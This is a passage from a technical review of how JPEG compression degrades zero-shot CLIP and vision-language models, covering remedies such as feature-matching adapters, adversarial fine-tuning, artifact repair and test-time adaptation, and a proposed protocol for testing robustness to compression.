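### Matching the features of the original image

The adapter of Zhang and colleagues changes the encoder itself. They start with a copy of a vision-language model's image encoder and train it on compressed pictures, while the original encoder processes the uncompressed versions. The loss is the squared difference between the two sets of features:

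loss = ‖ new encoder(compressed image) − original encoder(original image) ‖².

The new encoder also adds a learned vector, which identifies the codec and compression level, to the position information of every patch. The language model is unchanged. Training used more than 110,000 COCO photographs, three codecs at four compression levels each, and four A100 GPUs. It ran for 100,000 steps of 24 image crops each, or 2.4 million crops.

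The adapter described earlier recovered most of the average drop from JPEG on questions about objects and scenes, but little on reading text. When it wasn't told the codec, its average gain with JPEG fell only slightly, from 12.62 to 11.86 points on POPE and from 12.88 to 11.01 on SEEDBench. However, this version could lower scores on lightly compressed images, apparently because it had learned corrections suited to heavy damage. A CLIP encoder trained this way would also need many mildly compressed images, since Zhang and colleagues used JPEG qualities of only 1 to 6.

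The adapter also transferred to some codecs absent from its training. With HM, a traditional codec that Zhang and colleagues labeled as JPEG for this test, scores rose by 2.98 points on POPE and 3.12 on SEEDBench. With DiffEIC, a diffusion-based codec, results were mixed, and scores fell slightly on three of six benchmarks.

Feature matching suits zero-shot CLIP because it doesn't use class names in training. It trains the encoder to give a compressed image nearly the same embedding as its original. If this works, the image keeps nearly the same similarity to every text description. Training on labels teaches the encoder to separate the classes in the training set, which may make it worse at matching images to other descriptions.

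The size of "nearly" matters. Let e be the embedding of the original and ê the new encoder's embedding of the compressed copy, both scaled to length 1, and let t₁ and t₂ be the text embeddings of two classes. The gap between the two class scores changes by at most

‖ê − e‖ × ‖t₁ − t₂‖.

Suppose the original image's cosine similarity is 0.02 higher with "truck" than with "automobile", and the two text embeddings have a cosine of 0.9 with each other. The distance between the text embeddings is then 0.447, and the order of the classes is guaranteed to stay the same if ê lies within 0.045 of e, which requires a cosine of at least 0.999 between the two image embeddings. This is the worst case, and most errors of that size wouldn't point in the direction that reverses the order. But it shows why a modest increase in similarity between compressed and original embeddings doesn't guarantee correct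 labels.

Zhang and colleagues showed that feature matching helps with JPEG compression, but they tested the adapter on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which pass many patch features to a language model. It may not work for CLIP, which represents each image as a single embedding. The earlier study that fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 on compressed ImageNet images is more relevant, but it measured how the embeddings moved rather than the encoder's accuracy on compressed images after fine-tuning.

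Anyone who controls the compression can also change the codec, though this doesn't help with existing JPEG files. TransTIC adapts a neural codec called TIC to machine recognition. When fine-tuned for the vision-language model's encoder, it gained only 0.18 points over TIC on POPE, while the adapter alone gained 2.43 and the two together gained 3.02.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

FARE, a method for defending CLIP against adversarial attacks, uses a similar loss. For each training image x, it searches for a slightly altered copy x′ whose embedding is as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of x, then trains the new encoder to reduce that distance. If x′ were a JPEG copy of x instead, this would be Zhang and colleagues' feature matching applied to CLIP's final embedding.

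Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, compared FARE with several alternatives on ViT-B/16. One alternative, TeCoA, trains the encoder to pick the right class name for each attacked image. Their method, QT-AFT, combines FARE's loss with a loss that matches attacked images to detailed captions written by another model. All three methods use ImageNet for training, with attacks that change each color value by up to 4 gray levels.

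The results support the argument for feature matching. TeCoA scored 63.3% on unaltered ImageNet pictures, compared with 50.6% for FARE, but it averaged 43.3% on 16 other datasets, where FARE averaged 50.3%. Training on class names had evidently tied TeCoA's encoder to ImageNet's classes. QT-AFT averaged 51.6% on the same 16 datasets and was also the most accurate under attack, with 25.8% compared with 22.4% for FARE and 21.8% for TeCoA.

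Such training may help with compression, because an encoder that ignores every change of up to 4 gray levels should also ignore JPEG errors of that size. In the example of a sharp edge inside a gray block, errors stayed within 3 levels at quality 75 but reached 8 at quality 25, twice the limit used in training. An encoder might still tolerate errors above that limit, because JPEG errors aren't chosen to do the most harm.

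The drop in accuracy on uncompressed images after adversarial training is clearer. The table compares the adversarially trained encoders' scores on these images with Chen and colleagues' scores for the original ViT-B/16.

| Encoder | Images | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | uncompressed | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Original CLIP | JPEG quality 75 | 77.0% | 97.1% |
| Original CLIP | JPEG quality 25 | 48.5% | 90.5% |
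| TeCoA | uncompressed | 75.2% | 91.7% |
| FARE | uncompressed | 64.5% | 91.8% |
| QT-AFT | uncompressed | 70.9% | 95.8% |

The original encoder is more accurate on JPEGs at quality 75 than any of these three is on undamaged images, so they would be less accurate than the original at that setting unless compression improved their predictions. At quality 25 they could be more accurate than the original on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy falls to 48.5%. They have a much smaller margin on STL-10, since FARE's accuracy on undamaged images is only 1.3 points above the original's at quality 25. The comparison is approximate because Waseda and colleagues used a slightly different prompt and only 1,000 images per dataset.

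Tasks that need fine detail may suffer more. LLaVA is a vision-language model built on CLIP's image encoder. Replacing that encoder with FARE's lowered LLaVA's score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, from 37.3 to 26.9 without any attack.

Training ViT-B/16 took about 10 hours on one A100, and ViT-L/14 took about six days on four A100s. Constructing the attacks took much of that time, since each one requires ten gradient steps. Making a JPEG copy requires no gradient steps, so feature matching on compressed images should be considerably faster. It would also train the encoder on JPEG distortion itself, which makes it the more promising choice when compression is the only concern.

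### Repairing the image before encoding

Artifact removal leaves CLIP unchanged and uses a separate network to estimate the original image from the decoded JPEG. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* proposed such a method for recognition networks in 2020, and its training needs no labels. Ramos and colleagues list artifact correction among the methods known to improve the zero-shot performance of vision-language models, but the 2020 paper predates CLIP.

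If a JPEG file stores the whole number n for a coefficient and the quantization table entry is Q, the original coefficient lay between (n − ½)Q and (n + ½)Q. An ordinary decoder always uses the midpoint, nQ, but a repair network can use the surrounding image to make a better estimate within that range.

The sky described earlier is a favorable case for repair. Compression at quality 25 turns it into flat strips, but a repair network can infer the smooth slope from the steps between them. That slope is also consistent with the stored data, because a stored zero allows any coefficient from −11 to 11 when the quantization table entry is 22.

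Fine stripes are harder to restore because, with a quantization table entry of 102, a stored zero could stand for strong stripes, weak stripes or a plain surface. If the neighboring blocks have lost the pattern too, the picture doesn't contain enough information to distinguish these cases. The network can leave the area smooth or invent a texture. Invented texture might mislead CLIP more than a smooth area would. Generative codecs seem to mislead it this way when they replace letters with other shapes.

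A repair network should process the image at the resolution at which it was compressed, before the software resizes it for CLIP, because the JPEG blocks are still 8 pixels wide at that point. This means running a second network for each repaired image, but any CLIP encoder can use the result, and images that were never compressed can skip the step.

A fair test would compare zero-shot accuracy on the originals, the JPEGs and the repaired JPEGs. It would also run the originals through the repair network, since a network that smooths everything could lower accuracy on good images. Measuring visual quality is not enough, because Zhang and colleagues found that a vision-language model can do poorly on a picture that scores well on pixel-level quality.

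### Adapting CLIP to the images it receives

Test-time adaptation needs neither original images nor labels. One common approach, known from a method called Tent, adjusts the model to make its predictions more definite. It does so by minimizing their entropy,

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

which is largest when all classes are equally probable and zero when one class has a probability of 1.

A low-entropy prediction can be wrong. In the truck example at quality 50, ViT-B/32 gave "truck" a probability of 0.31 and chose "automobile". Lowering the entropy of that prediction would most likely strengthen the error. Adapting on a batch can still help if most predictions are right and the images are damaged in the same way, because a change that suits the majority may also correct some of the rest.

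WATT (weight average test-time adaptation) was designed for CLIP. It adapts the model with several differently worded prompts, using the model's own predictions as provisional labels, and then averages the resulting weights. Averaging reduces the influence of an error caused by one wording on the final model.

Later methods have produced large gains on JPEG images, though not reliably. On CIFAR-100-C, as described earlier, *Semantic Anchor Transport* raised accuracy considerably, while Zero lowered it. Both tests used only images compressed at the benchmark's strongest JPEG setting. A website's uploads would mix many JPEG settings with undamaged images, and a model that has just adapted to one kind may do worse on the next.

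Methods that update weights at test time must compute gradients for as long as the model is in use, whereas an encoder fine-tuned on compressed images runs at its usual speed after training. Test-time updates can also give the same picture different labels depending on which images came before it. Test-time adaptation therefore suits a large batch from a single source better than individual requests.

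### Choosing what to train on with attribution maps

None of the remedies above uses an attribution map to decide which images, regions or frequencies to train on. TGA-ZSR, another defense against attacks, comes closest because it uses text-guided attention maps. In Waseda and colleagues' comparison, it kept 88.7% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, more than the other defenses, but averaged only 10.3% under attack on the 16 datasets. They note that it was developed on a smaller dataset with 64-pixel images, which may explain the weak result. The comparison therefore provides little evidence for or against using maps to guide training.

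Training can favor the images whose loss rises most under compression. These can be found by running the encoder on each original and its compressed copy, without an attribution map. Attribution helps only within an image, where augmentation could more often damage the regions or DCT frequencies to which it assigns the largest shares of the increase.

Such a method would need a function to attribute that doesn't require class labels, because most captioned images have none. The feature-matching loss would serve. For an original x0 and a frozen encoder E, let

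F(x) = ‖E(x) − E(x0)‖².

The feature error is zero at the original image, so by completeness the pixels' shares add up to the compressed copy's total feature error. The same calculation on DCT coefficients would show which frequencies cause the error, and training augmentation could then use quantization tables that round those frequencies more coarsely.

At 50 gradient calculations per map, making one map for each of Zhang and colleagues' 110,000 photographs at a single JPEG quality would take 5.5 million calculations, more than twice the number of crops in their training run. The maps would also go out of date as the encoder learned, so the software would have to recompute them or work from a small sample. Averages by frequency are more practical than maps of individual pixels, since a few thousand pictures might be enough to estimate 64 numbers for brightness and 64 for each color channel.

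To justify the extra computation, guided training would have to outperform training with the same amount of compression damage placed at random. It would also have to outperform training that targets the pixels or coefficients JPEG changed most, which can be found without gradients.

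## How to test a model's robustness to compression

Comparing models or remedies requires a test that changes only the compression. Whoever runs the test must make many choices about how to apply JPEG, and some of them can change the score as much as mild compression does.

### One quality factor can mean different damage

A quality factor doesn't fully describe the compression, because JPEG programs use different functions to turn the factor into a quantization table (*What's in the Image?*, 2020). libjpeg's rule is one example. *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression* (2020) notes that cameras, editing software and social media sites use their own programs and tables. Every JPEG file stores its tables, so a tester can report them alongside the quality factor.

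The color setting also matters, because CLIP-like encoders respond to the difference between 4:2:0 (the usual subsampling) and 4:4:4 (color at full resolution). In the six-setting test by Ramos and colleagues, a classifier that could recognize only the JPEG quality would have been right at most half the time, but accuracy exceeded 80% with some encoders.

Implementations of 4:2:0 can calculate color differently. libjpeg averages the color values in each square, but *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?* (2022) describes a version that copies the top-left pixel's color values to the other three. In the earlier example of red bleeding into gray, averaging turned the gray pixels into roughly 217, 90 and 90, while copying from a red top-left pixel would turn them into about 255, 52 and 52. The same paper compares 4:2:0 with 4:4:4 because, if subsampling causes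 much of the harm, users could turn it off without making files much larger. No published test seems to make this comparison for zero-shot CLIP.

The uncompressed reference should be a lossless file such as a PNG, not a JPEG at quality 100. *High-Perceptual Quality JPEG Decoding via Posterior Sampling* (2022) saved face photographs with libjpeg at quality 100, without subsampling and with blocks of a single pixel, settings that should have preserved them perfectly. Small errors remained unless the software also skipped the color conversion. For example, a pure blue pixel (0, 0, 255) becomes (0, 0, 254) when its brightness and color values are rounded to whole numbers.

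### Decoding, resizing and image size

A tester should use one JPEG decoder and one resizing method throughout, because changing either can also affect accuracy. Two decoders can turn the same file into slightly different pixels, partly because some use a faster, less exact inverse DCT. *SysNoise* (2023) trained ImageNet classifiers with one image library and then tested them with other decoders and resizing methods, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points on average. By comparison, JPEG compression at quality 75 lowers ViT-L/14's accuracy on STL-10 by only 0.4 points. *SysNoise* didn't test CLIP, however, and larger models in the same family tended to lose less.

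A tester should also state whether they compressed the images before or after resizing them, since the order determines the size of the JPEG blocks that reach the encoder. Chen and colleagues don't state the order, which makes their CIFAR-10 scores harder to reproduce.

*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021), a paper on image generators, provides further evidence for the effect of image size. It compressed photographs from FFHQ, a collection of portraits, at several resolutions and measured the effect with FID, which compares the statistics of two image sets' features in a neural network. JPEG changed the FID more for smaller images. The portraits came from the same collection at every resolution, so subject matter probably doesn't explain the difference, as it might between CIFAR-10 and STL-10. However, FID uses a different network from CLIP and doesn't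 measure whether labels are correct.

### Earlier compression in the data

Existing JPEG damage in a dataset can hide or reverse the effect of further compression. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* gives an example with StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on JPEGs of quality 75. Compressing the generator's output improved its FID from 4.00 to 3.48 (lower is better). The best result came at quality 87, probably because the generator had already reproduced some of the JPEG artifacts. The paper recommends storing datasets for image generation as PNGs.

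A model's robustness also depends on how heavily its training images were compressed. *Scaling Training Data with Lossy Image Compression* (2024) trained models on images at six compression levels of JPEG XL, a newer format than JPEG, and tested each model at all six. Accuracy was usually highest when the test images had the same compression level as the training images. It dropped most when models trained on lightly compressed images were tested on heavily compressed ones. Two CLIP models could therefore differ in robustness only because the images in their web-collected training sets had different mixes of compression.

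### Prompts and scores

Chen and colleagues kept the text around the class name fixed because, they note, it heavily influences CLIP's accuracy. Using a single prompt makes the comparison between JPEG quality levels fair, but another prompt might give a different drop in accuracy. Testing several prompts takes little extra compute, because the tester can reuse the image embeddings.

The same errors can also affect accuracy and class-averaged precision differently. Suppose a test has 100 trucks and 100 automobiles, and compression biases the model toward "automobile", so that it labels all the automobiles correctly but mislabels 80 of the trucks as automobiles. Accuracy is then 60%, while precision averaged over the two classes is about 78%.

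Accuracy is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Precision is 100% for "truck", because every image the model labels "truck" shows one, and 56% for "automobile". The mean of the two precisions is 78%, which hides much of the damage. It is clearest to report overall accuracy and the share of each class that the model labels correctly.

### When mild compression reorders models

Compression too mild for most people to see can change which model ranks higher. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian et al., 2025) tested nine vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, with the same questions and prompts at the default JPEG setting and at qualities 70, 80 and 90.

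One test was the relative-depth task from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. The model must judge which of two marked points in a picture is closer to the camera. The models' ranking changed considerably between JPEG settings. On MME, a conventional benchmark the study used for comparison, only one ranking inversion occurred across all four settings.

Feng and colleagues report how models rank under compression but not their accuracies, so the changes in accuracy could be small. In their standard results for BLINK's relative-depth task, the models in second to sixth place all score between 75.29% and 77.65%. Every score there is a multiple of 1/85, which suggests a test of 85 questions. Those five models would then have 64 to 66 correct answers each, and two changed answers could reorder them.

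The study does give accuracies for its marker experiments. Replacing the round marker with a square one lowered InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 76.47% to 63.53%, or 11 fewer correct answers, and moved it from fourth place to eighth. These figures don't measure how much JPEG changed its accuracy.

Feng and colleagues attribute the contrast with MME to the depth task's need for fine visual detail. The small number of questions is probably another cause, since they write on their project page, *Visually Prompted Tasks are Fragile*, that JPEG compression changes the rankings much less when the dataset is larger.

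*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) saved phone photographs at JPEG qualities 100, 85 and 50. Accuracy hardly differed, but 7.6% of the photographs were labeled correctly in one version and wrongly in another. This share is called instability.

At the same rate, compression would change about six of 85 BLINK answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Even if each change were equally likely to help or hurt, the number of correct answers would typically shift by two or three, which is enough to reorder the closely ranked models even if they are equally robust.

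Comparing the share of answers that JPEG changes on BLINK and MME would help separate the two explanations. A much larger share on BLINK would mean the depth task is more sensitive, while similar shares would make test size and close scores the more likely explanation. Repeated runs at one setting would also be necessary, because Feng and colleagues discovered the effect when machines with different GPU software or JPEG settings gave different results.

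### Finding the point at which an answer changes

Testing a model at only a few fixed quality settings can miss the one at which its answer changes. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) searched for that point with 20 vision-language models in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*. In research on human perception, a "just noticeable difference" is the smallest change a person can detect.

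For JPEG, they used about 500 photographs, each compressed at every quality from 100 down to 1. They showed the model each original with a compressed copy, starting with the weakest compression, and asked whether it could see a difference. The threshold was the first level at which the model answered yes and kept answering yes for the next two levels. A separate language model rejected answers whose explanation contradicted the yes or no.

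They defined each level as 101 minus the quality factor, so an average level of 41.28 corresponds to an average quality factor of 59.7. The table gives some of their results.

| Viewer | Average level | Equivalent quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.28 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.38 | 56.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.43 | 54.6 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 52.09 | 48.9 |
| People | 52.68 | 48.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 76.85 | 24.2 |
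| Qwen-VL-Max | 82.56 | 18.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 85.75 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.82 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97.19 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.23 | 2.8 |

Four models detected a difference at milder compression than people did, although people were more sensitive to most other kinds of distortion. The comparison is approximate, because the 12 participants looked for the level at which the image appeared to flicker.

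The procedure doesn't include pairs of identical images, so a model that tends to answer yes could appear more sensitive to differences than it is. Invalid answers can make a model appear less sensitive, because the search treats them as failures to detect the difference, which raises the threshold. More than 80% of the responses from several models, including the DeepSeek-VL2 family and the smaller LLaVA-OneVision models, were incomplete.

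Detecting compression is also a different ability from answering correctly despite it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B typically reported no difference until the JPEG quality fell to about 3. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that similarly strong JPEG compression lowered a Qwen2.5-VL model's score on POPE by about 36 points. Goyal's *DistortBench* also tests whether models recognize distortion, using 13,500 multiple-choice questions and 18 models. A high score on such a test wouldn't show that a model's other answers stay correct when images are compressed.

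The search would suit CLIP if it used the class label instead of a question about differences. For each image that CLIP labels correctly, a tester could lower the quality step by step until the label is wrong at three steps in a row, which would give a threshold for that image. Requiring three wrong labels matters because the error in a JPEG coefficient can shrink as well as grow when the quality falls.

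### Compression that differs between classes

Most robustness tests compress every image the same way. Their average accuracy can hide a bias toward certain classes, because gains in one class offset losses in another. For example, if compression made a model more likely to answer "automobile", its accuracy could rise on automobiles and fall on other classes.

| Images compressed | Accuracy on trucks | Accuracy on automobiles | Average |
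|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| All | 60% | 95% | 77.5% |
| Trucks only | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Automobiles only | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |

When all the images are compressed equally, accuracy drops by only 2.5 points. If truck photographs come from a website that compresses its images and automobile photographs don't, it drops by 10 points. If only the automobile photographs come from such a website, compression appears to improve the model.

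Zero-shot CLIP labels each image independently, so a tester can calculate all these cases from one set of results. Let a(c, q) be the accuracy on class c at JPEG setting q. If each of C equally large classes has its own setting q_c, the overall accuracy is

(1/C) × Σ a(c, q_c).

Compressing each class at the setting where its accuracy is lowest gives the lowest overall accuracy of any assignment of settings to classes. With ten classes and four settings, there are more than a million possible assignments, but the tester can find the worst one by measuring each class's accuracy at each setting, which takes only 40 measurements. To avoid mistaking chance for a bias, the tester should choose the assignment using half of the images and measure its accuracy on the other half.

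This shortcut doesn't work for image search or nearest-neighbor classification, where the result also depends on the compression of the stored images. Those systems need a direct test like the one by Ramos and colleagues, in which only the wrong-class images share the query's compression. For a model fine-tuned on data that links compression to class, the test should swap the compression settings between classes.

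### A protocol for CLIP

A test could start with 10,000 large photographs, 1,000 from each of ten classes. Shrinking them strongly would average out most earlier JPEG damage. The researcher would store the small copies as PNGs and make these versions:

| Choice | Versions |
|---|---|
| Image size | 32, 96 and 224 pixels, from the same photographs |
| Order | compress and then enlarge to 224 pixels, or enlarge and then compress |
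| JPEG quality | 95, 75, 50 and 25 |
| Color | 4:2:0 and 4:4:4 |
| Reference | the PNG at each size, enlarged in the same way |

The order makes no difference at 224 pixels, so each photograph has 40 compressed versions and three references. That requires 430,000 runs of the image encoder. The report should name the JPEG library and its version, the quantization tables, the decoder and the resizing method. It should also give results for several prompts.

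**Changes for each image.** For photograph i, the change in loss is

d_i = loss(compressed copy) − loss(reference).

The average of d_i measures the typical harm, but a few confident errors can dominate it, so the tester should report the median too. The tester should also count the predicted labels that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

**Confidence intervals.** Feng and colleagues used a paired bootstrap for their marker experiments, and the same method works here. Software resamples the photographs with replacement, keeping all versions of each photograph together, and calculates the average change. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the 95% confidence interval.

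Pairing each image's results before and after compression makes small effects easier to detect. For example, if compression turns 60 of 1,000 labels from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, accuracy might fall from 80% to 78%. With pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 0.04 to 3.96 points. If the tester treated the two scores as coming from different images, the interval would be about −1.6 to 5.6 points, which includes zero.

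To estimate how much of the accuracy loss a better encoder could avoid, a researcher can fine-tune one copy of CLIP on compressed images and another on uncompressed images for the same length of time. The training set must not include any test photographs, and its JPEG settings must not depend on class or caption.

The number of models to train on compressed images depends on the purpose of the test. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* simulates a system that receives images of unknown quality, which requires one model for the whole quality range. Training a separate model for each quality should give a better estimate of the information gap, since accuracy tends to be highest when training and test compression match. Both kinds of model should also be run on the test with different compression for each class.

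The researcher would compute Integrated Gradients attributions for a random sample of perhaps 1,000 photographs, including images that CLIP labels correctly both before and after compression. The same pixel position shows different content in different photographs, so the researcher should convert the shares to DCT frequencies before averaging them. Positive and negative shares can cancel, so the results should include both the average share and its average magnitude. The researcher should also run the completeness check described earlier on each photograph.

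To check faithfulness, the researcher would use half of the sample to find the frequencies with the largest positive shares, then restore those frequencies in the other half. They would compare the resulting fall in loss with the fall from restoring the same number of frequencies, chosen either at random or because JPEG changed them most. The same bootstrap gives an interval for each difference.
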